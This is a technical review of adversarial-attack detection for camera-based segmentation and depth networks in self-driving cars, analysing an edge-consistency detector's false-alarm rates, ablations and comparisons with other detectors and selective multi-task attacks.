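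vote = [SSIM < θ]

The detector raises an alarm if at least two of the three votes are 1.

Thresholds are valid only for the network that produced the scores, so anyone who retrains the network has to set them again. The final model's segmentation–depth score averages 0.44, while the network trained on image–depth alone averages 0.24. A threshold taken from the final model could therefore flag most of the other network's clean images.

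Klingner and colleagues also state that with γ = 0 the detector never flags a clean image. This is guaranteed only for the images used to set the threshold, because a new clean image can score lower than all of them and be flagged.

The two image–output scores can trigger an alarm even when the tasks agree, but the segmentation–depth score cannot trigger one alone, however low it is.

In many scenes this hardly matters, because a damaged depth map disagrees with both the photograph and the segmentation and so lowers two scores. The rule fails where the photograph has little contrast. For example, an attacker might erase from the depth map a dark car that stands in front of a dark hedge. The photograph has almost no edge there, so the image–depth score improves when the depth edge disappears. The segmentation–image score doesn't change if the segmentation is intact and the added texture is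 negligible. Only the segmentation–depth score falls, so the detector raises no alarm.

A builder could let disagreement between segmentation and depth trigger an alarm on its own, at a stricter threshold. This would add false alarms in scenes where the two differ without an attack, such as a street full of overlapping parked cars.

### Five per cent of what?

The vote changes the false-alarm rate, and by how much depends on whether the three pairs go wrong on the same images. Let each pair wrongly flag a share p of clean images. If the pairs err independently, the share with at least two wrong votes is

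3p²(1 − p) + p³

For p = 5%, this is 0.7%. If all three pairs err on the same images, the vote flags exactly those images and the rate stays at 5%.

The false alarm rate can also exceed 5%. Among 200 clean images, each pair gives 10 wrong votes, for a total of 30. A false alarm requires at least two wrong votes on the same image, so there can be at most 15 false alarms, or 7.5%. The rate reaches this maximum when every image with a wrong vote has exactly two. The rate on real street scenes is probably between 0.7% and 5%, because shadows and kerbs tend to lower two scores at once.

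A detection rate "at 5% false alarms" therefore depends on whether the 5% applies to each pair or to the final vote. If it applies to each pair, the complete detector may have a false alarm rate far below 5%. If it applies to the vote, each pair can use a looser threshold, and the detector would catch more attacks. With independent errors, each pair could flag about 13.5% of clean images before the vote reached 5%.

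The wording in Klingner and colleagues suggests, but does not establish, that the 5% false positive rate applies after the vote. Their formulas define γ for a single pair, but they describe fixing the false positive rate of the detector and conclude that 5% of clean images are wrongly classified as perturbed. Their KITTI results fit this reading. At strength 1, the detector flags 5% or 6% of images for every type of perturbation they tried. Changes that small should barely move the scores, so these figures should be close to the rate for clean images. A rate of 5% per pair could produce them only if the pairs nearly always gave false alarms on the same images.

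Klingner and colleagues have published their code, so counting the final alarms on clean images would settle the question. Anyone building a similar detector can avoid the ambiguity by adjusting the three thresholds together until the vote's false-alarm rate matches the chosen rate.

### False alarms on the road

The system processes 20 images a second on an Nvidia Tesla P100, a data-centre graphics card. The network takes almost all of the computing time, so the check adds almost no delay. At 20 images a second, a 5% false-alarm rate means one false alarm a second, or 3,600 an hour.

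Even the 5% rate is uncertain when it is estimated from 200 images. Ten alarms among 200 clean images are compatible with a true rate of roughly 2% to 9% at the 95% confidence level, or 24 to 108 false alarms a minute. Estimating the rate to within one percentage point would take about 1,800 independent images.

Klingner and colleagues found a threshold that caught every image under a strong FGSM perturbation (strength 16) with no false alarms on clean images. With 200 clean images, however, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 18 false alarms a minute.

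False alarms matter all the more because attacks should be rare. Let q be the share of frames that an attacker has perturbed, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are genuine is

D·q / ( D·q + F·(1 − q) )

If a car drives for 100 hours and is attacked once, for 10 seconds, it processes 7.2 million frames, of which 200 are perturbed. With the 42% detection rate for FGSM at strength 4, the detector raises 84 genuine alarms and about 360,000 false ones, so one alarm in about 4,300 is genuine. A perfect detection rate would improve this only to one in 1,800, so nearly all the possible improvement would come from lowering the false-alarm rate.

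A planning system could wait for several alarms close together, since it could not brake at each one. During the attack, about 8 of every 20 frames set off an alarm, compared with 1 in 20 on clean road. The car could react only when at least 5 of the 20 frames in a second are flagged. If frames were independent, this rule would catch the attack in about 97% of attacked seconds and give a false warning in 0.3% of clean ones, or about nine an hour. At 50 km/h, the car would travel 14 m while waiting a full second.

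Frames in a video are far from independent. At 50 km/h the car moves only 0.7 m between frames, so a row of trees that lowers the scores in one frame will lower them in the next ten as well. The estimate of nine false warnings an hour is therefore much too low. Measuring how long these runs of low scores last would require continuous recordings of ordinary driving, because the 200 KITTI images are separate scenes.

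### Clean data for the thresholds

Klingner and colleagues set their thresholds on the same validation images that they used for the results, so the false-alarm rate is 5% by construction. They did not test whether that rate holds on new clean images. They also chose the weight of 0.003 on the KITTI validation set. A fair test needs three separate sets of images: one to train the network, one to set the weight and the thresholds, and one to measure false alarms and detection.

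New images from the same streets would not be enough to set the alarm threshold. Both KITTI and Cityscapes consist of daytime recordings in fair weather, nearly all from Germany. *Improving Online Performance Prediction for Semantic Segmentation* (Klingner, 2021) discusses domain shift, the problem segmentation networks face when images differ from their training data. A consistency detector inherits this problem from its network. In an unfamiliar city, the network may misplace class boundaries, which lowers the consistency scores without any attack.

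Darkness and rain also change the photograph. At night a camera amplifies a weak signal, which makes the image grainy. Headlights create bright patches on the road, and wet roads reflect cars and traffic lights, but neither the patches nor the reflections correspond to a change in the road's depth or class. Klingner and colleagues found that plain random noise sets off their detector, so a grainy night image could well do so too.

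Even a moderate shift in clean scores has a large effect on false alarms. If a pair's clean scores follow a bell curve, a 5% threshold lies 1.64 standard deviations below their average. When new conditions lower the average by one standard deviation, the pair flags 26% of clean images instead of 5%. Raising the average by the same amount cuts false alarms to 0.4%, but an attack then has to lower the score further to be detected.

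Mixing all conditions into one collection doesn't solve this. If a tenth of the images show night scenes, a detector that flags half of those and none of the daytime images has an overall false-alarm rate of only 5%, but it would be useless after dark. A builder should therefore measure the false-alarm rate separately for each condition, and may need different thresholds for day and night.

Each of those measurements needs its own clean images, and consecutive frames are a poor source. At 20 frames a second, 1,800 frames is a minute and a half of driving, perhaps along a single street. The images should come from many drives, and each drive should go entirely into either the threshold set or the test set. If neighbouring frames ended up in both, the test would contain near-copies of the images used to set the thresholds, and the measured false-alarm rate would be lower than the rate on the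 road.

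## Reported detection rates and what produces them

In 2022, Klingner and colleagues tested their detector on 200 KITTI images and 500 Cityscapes images. They perturbed the images with four kinds of attack and two kinds of random noise, each at six strengths, and counted how many the detector flagged at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The results show clearly how often the detector flags perturbed images but provide much less evidence about why it flags them.

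### Detection by attack and strength

The strengths in this table are root mean squares in grey levels, and the entries are the percentages of images flagged:

| Images | Perturbation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | FGSM | 6 | 11 | 42 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| KITTI | BIM | 6 | 7 | 28 | 74 | 98 | 99 |
| KITTI | PGD | 6 | 5 | 31 | 71 | 96 | 91 |
| KITTI | O-PGD | 6 | 9 | 26 | 62 | 99 | 100 |
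| KITTI | Gaussian noise | 6 | 12 | 49 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| KITTI | Salt-and-pepper noise | 5 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 99 | 100 |
| Cityscapes | FGSM | 9 | 43 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cityscapes | BIM | 10 | 38 | 86 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Cityscapes | PGD | 10 | 37 | 85 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Cityscapes | O-PGD | 11 | 37 | 89 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cityscapes | Gaussian noise | 11 | 49 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
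| Cityscapes | Salt-and-pepper noise | 4 | 4 | 11 | 65 | 100 | 100 |

BIM, the basic iterative method, repeats FGSM in small steps, much as PGD does. O-PGD is a variant of PGD designed to evade detectors. Gaussian noise adds a random amount to every colour value, and salt-and-pepper noise turns scattered pixels black or white. The FGSM, BIM and PGD attacks here target only the segmentation.

Klingner and colleagues conclude that their method reliably detects all perturbations from strength 8 upwards. On Cityscapes this is true of the attacks, but the detector misses 35% of images with salt-and-pepper noise at strength 8. It isn't true on KITTI, where the detector misses 29% of PGD images and 38% of O-PGD images at strength 8 and reaches a 90% detection rate for every perturbation only at strength 16.

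At strength 4, the detector flags 42% of FGSM images on KITTI and 100% on Cityscapes. The gap is almost as wide for Gaussian noise (49% and 99%), so it probably comes from the clean images and their scores and has little to do with how attacks work. The network learned segmentation from Cityscapes labels and segments Cityscapes images better. Its clean scores may therefore vary less on that dataset, which would allow a threshold closer to the average. Klingner and colleagues don't report the spread of the clean scores, so this is a guess.

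Cityscapes is the fairer test of the design, because the design was chosen on KITTI and then kept unchanged. But setting the thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate on Cityscapes presumably still required clean Cityscapes images. The results on the two datasets differ so much that nobody can predict the detection rate for a new camera in a new city without measuring it.

### Where the network fails without an alarm

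Klingner and colleagues acknowledge that PGD at strengths up to 4 can largely fool the network without being detected. On KITTI, the detector flags 5% of PGD images at strength 2, no higher than its rate on clean images.

An earlier experiment gives an idea of how much damage such weak perturbations do. In their 2020 study of joint training on depth and segmentation, Klingner and colleagues measured what share of its clean mIoU a network kept on perturbed Cityscapes images. That network also has a ResNet-18 encoder and two decoders, and the study defines strength in the same way, but the network's training didn't include the edge-consistency loss. The table puts its results next to the detection rates from 2022:

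| Strength | FGSM: mIoU kept (2020) | FGSM: images flagged (2022) | Gaussian noise: mIoU kept (2020) | Gaussian noise: images flagged (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5% | 9% | 99.4% | 11% |
| 2 | 59.9% | 43% | 97.0% | 49% |
| 4 | 52.2% | 100% | 87.5% | 99% |
| 8 | 31.9% | 100% | 61.4% | 100% |
| 16 | 14.5% | 100% | 28.0% | 100% |

FGSM at strength 1 cuts the 2020 network's mIoU from 67.4% to about 43%. If it affects the 2022 network similarly, that network loses over a third of its segmentation accuracy while the alarm rate rises only from 5% to 9%. FGSM takes a single step, so an attacker using more computing time could probably reduce accuracy further at the same strength.

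Much smaller changes can be enough. Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, attacked a randomly chosen image and got a normally trained network to label 99.18% of its pixels wrongly. No colour value changed by more than 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.28 grey levels, which is well below strength 1. Saving the image in whole grey levels would remove the perturbation, because every value would round back to the original, so an attacker would have to alter the values after that rounding, inside the car's software. The result also comes from one image and a different network, so it shows how small a damaging perturbation can be but not how common such cases are.

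Halmosi and Jelasity estimate that a perturbation becomes visible when its largest change to any pixel reaches about 0.015, or 3.8 grey levels. By that estimate, a person can see FGSM perturbations at strengths 8, 16 and 32, where the detector does best. Visible perturbations are still dangerous, since nobody inspects a car's camera images while it drives. But these three easy cases make up half of an average over the six strengths.

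Klingner and colleagues propose using the detector against strong perturbations and training the network on perturbed images to withstand weak ones, up to a limit they put between 4 and 8 grey levels. Halmosi and Jelasity's experiments make this look feasible. They trained segmentation networks on perturbations of up to 0.03, or 7.7 grey levels, and the networks became reasonably robust but lost some accuracy on clean images. Retraining would require new detection thresholds, though, and could raise or lower the detection rates.

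### Which comparisons set off the alarm

To find out which parts of the detector matter, Klingner and colleagues changed or removed them one at a time and repeated the FGSM test. This kind of experiment is called an ablation. For Cityscapes, the percentages flagged were:

| Version | Strength 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | Average, strengths 1–32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 9 | 43 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
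| Full method with a VGG-16 encoder | 23 | 36 | 87 | 100 | 74 |
| Image–depth score only | 8 | 35 | 97 | 100 | 73 |
| Trained without the edge-consistency loss | 10 | 27 | 82 | 100 | 70 |
| Segmentation–image score only | 0 | 4 | 98 | 100 | 67 |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline | 10 | 22 | 50 | 92 | 62 |
| Mean absolute error instead of SSIM | 5 | 11 | 45 | 100 | 60 |
| Binary edges | 6 | 8 | 27 | 86 | 54 |

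Every version detects 99% or 100% of images at strengths 16 and 32. These two strengths add 33 points to each average, which makes the versions look more alike than they are. At strength 4, the rates range from 27% to 100%.

The edge-consistency loss helps most at strengths where detection is moderately difficult. It raises the detection rate from 82% to 100% at strength 4 on Cityscapes, and from 70% to 97% at strength 8 on KITTI. The loss barely changed the average clean scores, so perhaps it improved detection mainly by raising the lowest ones. Chance differences between single training runs could also explain some of the gain.

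The image–depth score alone, which needs no segmentation, has an average detection rate of 73%, only 2 points below the full method. The segmentation–image score alone, which needs no depth map, gives 67%. Klingner and colleagues present both results as evidence that their approach also suits single-task networks, but they don't make clear whether they retrained the network for one task or only ignored part of its output. If they kept the multi-task network and the same attack, the image–depth score detected nearly every strength-4 attack aimed at the segmentation.

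The table has no row for the segmentation–depth score alone. This is the only score that measures agreement between the two tasks, so the results don't show how much that agreement contributes. The score might detect almost nothing, or it might detect the same images as the other scores and so add little. It would help to add one row with the segmentation–depth score alone and another with both image–output scores but without the segmentation–depth score.

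Under a weak attack (strength 1), the segmentation–image score alone flags 0% of perturbed images, compared with 5% of clean ones. About 25 of the 500 clean images score below the threshold, but after the attack at most two do, allowing for rounding. The perturbation must therefore have raised the scores of nearly all the images that previously caused false alarms, making them look more consistent than they did before.

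The version with binary edges is the most informative about texture. It sets the strongest 5% of changes in the photograph and the depth map to 1 and everything else to 0. An FGSM perturbation of strength 4 changes the difference between two neighbouring colour values by at most 8 grey levels, which is usually too little to reach the top 5% on an even surface such as asphalt. Binary edges therefore remove most of the added texture while keeping the outlines of cars and buildings. With them, detection at strength 4 falls from 100% to 27% on Cityscapes and from 42% to 12% on KITTI. It should fall much less if the full detector responds mainly to displaced or missing outlines. The detector evidently relies mostly on faint edges, although some of these may be ripples in the perturbed depth map, which binary edges also remove.

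Changing the encoder to VGG-16, an older image network, raises detection at strength 1 from 9% to 23%. Texture alone doesn't easily explain this difference, because an FGSM perturbation of a given strength adds about the same amount of texture whichever network it targets. The VGG-16 network's outputs may react more strongly, or its scores on clean images may vary less.

The baseline by Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel flags an image when the network assigns a low probability to its predicted classes, and doesn't compare edges. Klingner and colleagues adapted it from image classification to segmentation, and it detects half of the images at strength 4. The edge detector clearly does better in this test, but it also has access to the photograph, which the baseline doesn't use.

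### Random noise sets off the alarm too

The detector flags Gaussian noise about as often as an attack of the same strength, even though the noise isn't aimed at the network and does far less damage. At strength 4, it flags 49% of noisy images and 42% of FGSM images on KITTI, compared with 99% and 100% on Cityscapes. With 200 images, each KITTI figure has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

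Noise might damage the outputs, speckling the depth map and making the segmentation boundaries ragged, so that their edges no longer match each other or the photograph's. The outputs might instead stay nearly correct while noise fills the photograph's edge map with texture. This would lower the scores that compare the photograph with each output enough to trigger an alarm.

The results at strength 2 on Cityscapes suggest that texture, rather than damage to the segmentation, causes the alarms. The 2020 network keeps 97% of its mIoU under noise and 60% under FGSM, but the detector flags 49% of noisy images and 43% of FGSM images. If segmentation damage caused the alarms, FGSM should set off many more of them than noise does. However, the comparison combines two networks, and the 2020 study doesn't measure depth under noise. Noise could put ripples in the depth map that lower the scores but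 hardly affect the segmentation.

Gaussian noise triggers slightly more alarms than FGSM, which is consistent with it probably adding slightly more edge strength. On an even surface, Gaussian noise of strength 4 creates an average difference of 4.5 grey levels between neighbouring values, compared with the earlier rough estimate of 4 for FGSM.

Results for PGD suggest the same thing. Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection* that PGD does more damage than FGSM to a newer segmentation network from strength 4 upwards. Yet Klingner and colleagues' detector flags only 71% of PGD attacks at strength 8 on KITTI, compared with 97% of FGSM attacks. PGD may change many colour values by less than the permitted limit, and so add less texture at the same nominal strength.

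Another possible reason is that a badly wrong segmentation can contain few class edges. Maag, Resner and Fischer (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation*, found that under a similar repeated attack the network often predicted only a few classes, in large connected areas. On a patch of even road, the comparison gives better scores when there are no class edges, so a very damaging attack could score better than a milder one.

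The detection rates for salt-and-pepper noise fit both explanations. Turning a mid-grey pixel black or white changes it by about 127 grey levels, so a root mean square of 4 requires altering only about one pixel in a thousand, or some 120 pixels in a KITTI image. Nearly nine in ten of the 11-by-11-pixel SSIM windows contain no altered pixels, and the detector flags 6% of these images. At strength 16, the noise reaches about 85% of the windows, and the detector flags 99% of the images. The texture explanation predicts this pattern. But isolated altered pixels also do little harm to the outputs. On Görnhardt and colleagues' network, salt-and-pepper noise hardly affected the segmentation up to strength 4.

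A simple control experiment would separate the two causes. The detector normally takes the photograph's edges and the predictions from the same image, but a tester could take them from different versions of it:

| Photograph used for the edge map | Photograph given to the network | What can set off the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | ordinary mismatches (5% by design) |
| Perturbed | Clean | added texture only |
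| Clean | Perturbed | damage to the outputs only |
| Perturbed | Perturbed | both, as in the published results |

Klingner and colleagues don't report testing their detector with edges from the perturbed image and predictions from the clean one, or the reverse. If perturbed edges with clean predictions set off the alarm for about 40% of KITTI images at strength 4, texture alone could account for the published 42%. If that rate stayed near 5% and clean edges with perturbed predictions gave about 40%, the detector would be responding to damaged outputs. The segmentation–depth score would also show whether the damaged segmentation and depth outputs disagree with each other. None of this requires new training, and the published code should make it a small job.

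If texture causes the alarms, the detector can also raise one during ordinary driving, when a night image is grainy but both predictions are still good enough to drive by. At strength 2, it raises the alarm for half of the noisy Cityscapes images, although the 2020 network segments them almost as well as clean ones.

### Detectors that need only the segmentation

Detectors that use a segmentation network without depth prediction help show what the second task adds. *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* (2018), by Xiao and colleagues, proposes an early one that also checks consistency. It segments overlapping patches of an image separately and compares the labels where the patches overlap. On a clean image these labels should mostly agree, because the same pixels show the same objects. Xiao and colleagues report that the method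 can work even against strong attackers who know about it. Maag and colleagues point out that it requires many passes through the network and was tested only on attacks that force the network to output one particular segmentation.

Maag and Fischer proposed a cheaper method in *Uncertainty-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* (2023), and the 2024 study with Resner extends it. It measures how unsure the network is at each pixel, using the entropy of the class probabilities:

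entropy at i = −(1 / log S) · Σₛ yᵢₛ · log yᵢₛ

As in the training loss, yᵢₛ is the probability of class s at pixel i, and S is the number of classes. The entropy is 0 if the network is certain and 1 if all classes are equally likely. With 19 classes, a pixel whose probability is split evenly between road and pavement has an entropy of about 0.24. The simplest version of the detector averages the entropy over the image and compares the average with a threshold. Other versions add more measures of uncertainty and train a small classifier on them, in one case using examples of a single weak attack.

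Maag and colleagues tested these detectors on five segmentation networks and report an average accuracy of 89.36%. The detectors did poorly on repeated FGSM attacks that push the network towards any wrong answer, because the network was often confident about large regions it had labelled wrongly. An edge comparison might do better on some of these images if the attack leaves the depth map intact, since the boundaries of those regions might not match the outlines in the depth map. A second task could then add information that uncertainty can't provide, but this needs to be tested on such images.

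Görnhardt and colleagues, from the same university group as Klingner, check a single output for internal contradictions. Their network predicts a string of bits instead of one probability per class, and each class has its own code. With four classes, the codes could be 1111, 1010, 1100 and 1001, any two of which differ in half their bits. The network predicts each bit separately, so a perturbed image can produce a string such as 1011, which matches no class. A decoder finds the valid class probabilities closest to the predicted bits, and the remaining error measures the contradiction.

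Even on clean images, errors are larger at pixels where the network's confidence is low. A small additional network therefore learns from clean images how large the error usually is at each confidence level. The detector then counts the pixels whose error is above a threshold that only 15% of clean-image pixels with the same confidence should exceed.

This work uses Klingner and colleagues' definition of strength and the Cityscapes validation images, and it reports detection at 5% false alarms over strengths 1 to 16. Averaging the edge detector's results over the same five strengths puts the two side by side:

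| Perturbation | Edge detector (2022) | Bit-code detector (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 70% | 79% |
| PGD | 66% | 83% |
| Gaussian noise | 72% | 33% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 37% | 30% |

The table doesn't show which detector is better, because the networks differ and the PGD settings probably do too. Görnhardt and colleagues used SegFormer, a transformer network that segments Cityscapes with an mIoU of 76.5%. Still, a detector with one task and no depth map reaches rates at least as high against these two attacks.

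The noise results differ much more. The bit-code detector flags attacks over twice as often as Gaussian noise. At strength 4, its AUC is 0.94 for FGSM and 0.61 for Gaussian noise. Görnhardt and colleagues attribute the low figure to weak noise doing little damage to the segmentation. The edge detector does not show this gap between attacks and noise. The obvious difference is that the edge detector also uses the photograph itself, which again suggests that texture in the photograph triggers many of its alarms.

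Attacks that remove cars from the segmentation are harder to detect. Görnhardt and colleagues tested one that relabels car pixels as whatever is nearest to them and tries to keep the other labels. Even at its strongest, it left the network with about 70% of its mIoU, compared with under 3% for PGD. The bit-code detector flagged 32% of these images. The average entropy had an AUC of 0.45, so the attacked images looked slightly less suspicious than clean ones. The edge detector's published results don't include an attack of this kind, although a car missing from the segmentation should make it disagree with the depth output.

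Two other recent detectors use values from inside the network and don't need a depth map. *EGRNet* (2026) describes a segmentation network that flags attacks from the activations of its intermediate layers, and tests it on nine attacks, including universal perturbations and patches. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception* (Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu, 2026) uses statistics of features from ResNet-18 and ResNet-50.

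The headline figures for these detectors don't form a ranking:

| Detector | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Klingner and colleagues | 75% | detection at 5% false alarms, FGSM only, strengths 1–32 |
| Maag and colleagues | 89.36% | accuracy at the best threshold, averaged over many attacks and five networks |
| Görnhardt and colleagues | 0.80 | AUC over three attacks and two kinds of noise, strengths 1–16 |

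A detector's accuracy at its best threshold is a poor guide to its false alarm rate. If half the test images are clean, a detector that catches 84% of attacks with 5% false alarms has an accuracy of 89.5%, but so does one that catches every attack and flags 21% of clean images. The second detector would be useless in a car. Choosing the best threshold after seeing the results also makes accuracy higher than it would be on the road. Maag and colleagues also measured detection at 5% false alarms, which is the figure to compare with the edge detector's for the same attack at the same strength.

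Detection rates depend as much on the test as on the measure. When Görnhardt and colleagues ran Maag and colleagues' detector on their own network and perturbations, its AUC was 0.75. Their tests include weak noise that barely affects the network, which lowers the AUC of any detector that uses only the network's outputs. Görnhardt and colleagues' own method also did worse on BDD100K, a driving dataset with more varied scenes, where the best-performing version detected 40% of FGSM images at a 5% false alarm rate.

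### No independent replication found

A search of arXiv found no independent replication of the 2022 results and no test of the edge detector on a current network, though a rerun may have been published elsewhere. Chen and colleagues cite the detector but propose a different check, on object boxes and masks. Görnhardt and colleagues also cite it but compare their method with four other detectors, perhaps because the edge detector needs a depth map, which their network doesn't produce.

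The published rates therefore come from one group's tests of small networks at a low resolution, and newer networks could give quite different results. Maag and colleagues found that the two transformers in their study often withstood attacks better than the older designs, and that their own detector performed worse on those two. With the edge detector, sharper depth maps might raise the scores of clean images and make a disturbance easier to detect. If a weak attack left a network's outputs intact, the segmentation–depth score would have nothing to detect, though texture in the photograph could still trigger a detection.

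## Attacks on one task, on both tasks, and by an attacker who knows the detector

Most of the detection rates so far come from attacks on the segmentation alone. An attacker could also target the depth map, damage both outputs at once, or damage one while keeping the other accurate. The attacker may also know how the detector works, since its code is public.

### Attacking one task or both

Klingner and colleagues ran PGD on their network with three aims: to raise the segmentation loss, the depth loss, or the sum of the two. The entries are again the percentages of images flagged at 5% false alarms, for strengths 1 to 32:

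| Images | Task attacked | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Segmentation | 6 | 5 | 31 | 71 | 96 | 91 | 50 |
| KITTI | Depth | 5 | 5 | 16 | 64 | 100 | 100 | 48 |
| KITTI | Both | 6 | 6 | 26 | 74 | 98 | 93 | 51 |
| Cityscapes | Segmentation | 10 | 37 | 85 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 72 |
| Cityscapes | Depth | 6 | 23 | 75 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 67 |
| Cityscapes | Both | 9 | 39 | 84 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 72 |

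Attacking both tasks hardly improves detection compared with attacking the segmentation alone, although they conclude that it helps because it damages both outputs strongly. On KITTI, the joint attack sets off about six more alarms among 1,200 perturbed images, and on Cityscapes the average detection rates are equal. The differences at individual attack strengths go both ways. On KITTI, the detection rate drops from 31% to 26% at strength 4 and rises from 71% to 74% at strength 8, but each of these figures has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

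The detector flags the joint attack more often than the attack on depth alone, mainly at low strengths. At strength 4 on KITTI, it flags 62 of the 200 images when the attack targets the segmentation and only 32 when it targets depth. At strength 32, it flags every image from the depth attack but misses 18 from the segmentation attack, perhaps because a very strong attack leaves the segmentation with few class edges. The averages of 50% and 48% don't show either difference.

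The gap at strength 4 is weak evidence that the detector responds to more than added texture. Both attacks use PGD at the same strength, so if only texture mattered, the detector should flag them about equally often. But two perturbations with the same root mean square can differ in how much they vary between neighbouring pixels, and the edge maps respond only to that variation.

The joint attack may also act mainly on segmentation. Its detection rates stay close to those of the segmentation attack, as they would if the segmentation loss had much larger gradients than the depth loss and dominated their sum. Klingner and colleagues added the two losses without balancing them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation*, balanced the contributions of the two tasks when they computed a single perturbation against a depth network and a segmentation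 network. Klingner and colleagues' comparison gives detection rates but not the accuracy of either output after each attack, so it doesn't show how much extra damage the joint attack did to the depth map.

Their depth loss is an odd target for an attack because it penalises colour differences between video frames. Unless the code holds the comparison image fixed, part of the perturbation is wasted on changing the photograph's colours, which raises the loss without making the depth map worse.

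*Multi-Task Adversarial Attack* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2020) had already trained one network to produce perturbations for several tasks. Klingner and colleagues added the question of whether a detector would catch attacks on several tasks.

### How damage spreads through the encoder

An attack on one task usually also affects the other, because the decoders share an encoder. When Klingner and colleagues attacked only the segmentation, both outputs became less accurate as the attack grew stronger.

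Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy Multi-task Adversarial Attacks*, measured this spillover on Cityscapes. Their network predicts a segmentation, a part segmentation (which labels parts of objects) and disparity, the shift of a point between the views of two cameras, which is inversely proportional to its depth. They used PGD and limited the change to any colour value to 8/255, or 8 grey levels. The table also includes the selective attacks that are their main subject:

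| Attack | Segmentation mIoU | Part segmentation mIoU | Disparity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2% | 51.8% | 81.5 |
| Ordinary, on segmentation | 11.3% | 19.2% | 164.2 |
| Ordinary, on disparity | 16.1% | 14.2% | 824.8 |
| Selective, on segmentation | 10.0% | 52.1% | 81.5 |
| Selective, on disparity | 57.4% | 52.1% | 1008.4 |

The ordinary attack on the segmentation doubles the disparity error, although its loss does not include disparity. The ordinary attack on disparity does almost 90% as much damage to the segmentation as a direct attack. An attack aimed at the part segmentation leaves an mIoU of 14.7%, and the disparity attack damages that task slightly more.

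Sobh, Hamed and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multi-task Visual Perception for Autonomous Driving*, found much less spillover from segmentation to depth. Two of them also worked on the edge detector. They attacked a network for fisheye cameras mounted around a car, which has a shared ResNet-18 encoder and decoders for distance, segmentation, moving pixels and object boxes. They used 100 test images and ran each attack for 50 steps, without a fixed limit on the perturbation. The table covers the attacks that had access to the network's gradients and simply tried to make the target output as wrong as possible:

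| Task attacked | Change in distance map | Segmentation | Motion | Object boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.126 | −14% | −3% | −13% |
| Segmentation | 0.032 | −87% | −5% | −38% |
| Motion | 0.018 | −11% | −26% | −19% |
| Object boxes | 0.012 | −5% | −2% | −40% |
| None, image slightly blurred | 0.026 | −4% | −3% | −34% |

The percentages are relative losses in accuracy. The distance column compares each predicted map with the network's prediction for the clean image, not with true distances.

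The attack on segmentation destroys 87% of the segmentation's accuracy but moves the distance map by 0.032, barely more than a slight blur does. It therefore affects almost only the segmentation, although it wasn't designed to. An attack on the distance map can do much more damage to the other task. When Sobh and colleagues tried to make near pixels look far away, the segmentation lost 40% of its accuracy.

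In both studies, attacks on depth or distance seem to hurt segmentation more than attacks on segmentation hurt depth or distance. The measures exaggerate this difference a little, since mIoU can't fall below zero while depth error has no upper limit. A builder would still need to test the network in question before assuming that damage to one output comes with damage to the other.

Attacks on the other tasks hardly affect the motion task. Sobh and colleagues attribute this to the motion decoder using two frames, only one of which they perturbed. This protection would disappear if an attacker altered every frame.

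They also ran attacks without access to gradients, which needed larger perturbations and were less precise. One of them, meant to make moving objects look static, cut motion accuracy by 14%, segmentation by 25% and object detection by 35%. Without access to the network, an attacker thus tends to damage every task instead of only the chosen ones.

If the attack on segmentation spills over and damages the depth map too, all three rows for each dataset cover images with two damaged outputs, so their similar detection rates are unsurprising. None of the rows then measures detection when one output is badly wrong and the other is right, which is the case that a check between tasks should handle best.

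### Damaging one task and sparing the rest

The selective attack by Guo and colleagues produces exactly this case. They state its goal as a constrained problem:

maximise L_t(x + δ, y_t)

subject to L_i(x + δ, y_i) ≤ L_i(x, y_i) for every other task i, and ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here x is the image, δ the perturbation, L the loss of a task and y its correct answer. The attacker maximizes the loss of the target task t without raising the loss of any other task above its value on the clean image. The last condition limits the size of the perturbation, and the perturbed image must also be a valid image. An ordinary attack omits the condition on the other tasks.

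The strict condition is hard to satisfy in a shared network, so the attack uses an approximation that takes little more computing time than ordinary PGD. On Cityscapes at 8/255, the selective attack on segmentation cuts mIoU from 54.2% to 10.0% and leaves the disparity error at 81.5. The attack on disparity multiplies the disparity error by 12 and makes the segmentation slightly better than on the clean image.

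Both selective attacks damage their targets more than the ordinary attacks do. The requirement to spare the other tasks can't make a stronger attack possible, because the ordinary attack could have used any perturbation that meets it. The ordinary attack probably failed to find the most damaging perturbation, so the comparison doesn't show that an attack can spare the other tasks without becoming weaker. In most of the paper's other experiments, the selective attack is somewhat weaker, as expected.

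They repeated the test on NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes, with a network that also predicts surface normals (the direction a surface faces at each pixel). With the same limit of 8/255, the selective attacks gave:

| Task attacked | Segmentation mIoU | Depth error | Mean angular error of normals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 40.6 | 23.4° |
| Segmentation | 12.3% | 39.6 | 23.2° |
| Depth | 52.8% | 225.1 | 22.4° |
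| Normals | 46.9% | 38.0 | 63.3° |

In the third row, the depth error is more than five times its clean value, but the normals are slightly more accurate than on the clean input. The depth map and the normals should describe the same surfaces, so they are even more closely related than depth and segmentation, yet this attack degrades only the depth map.

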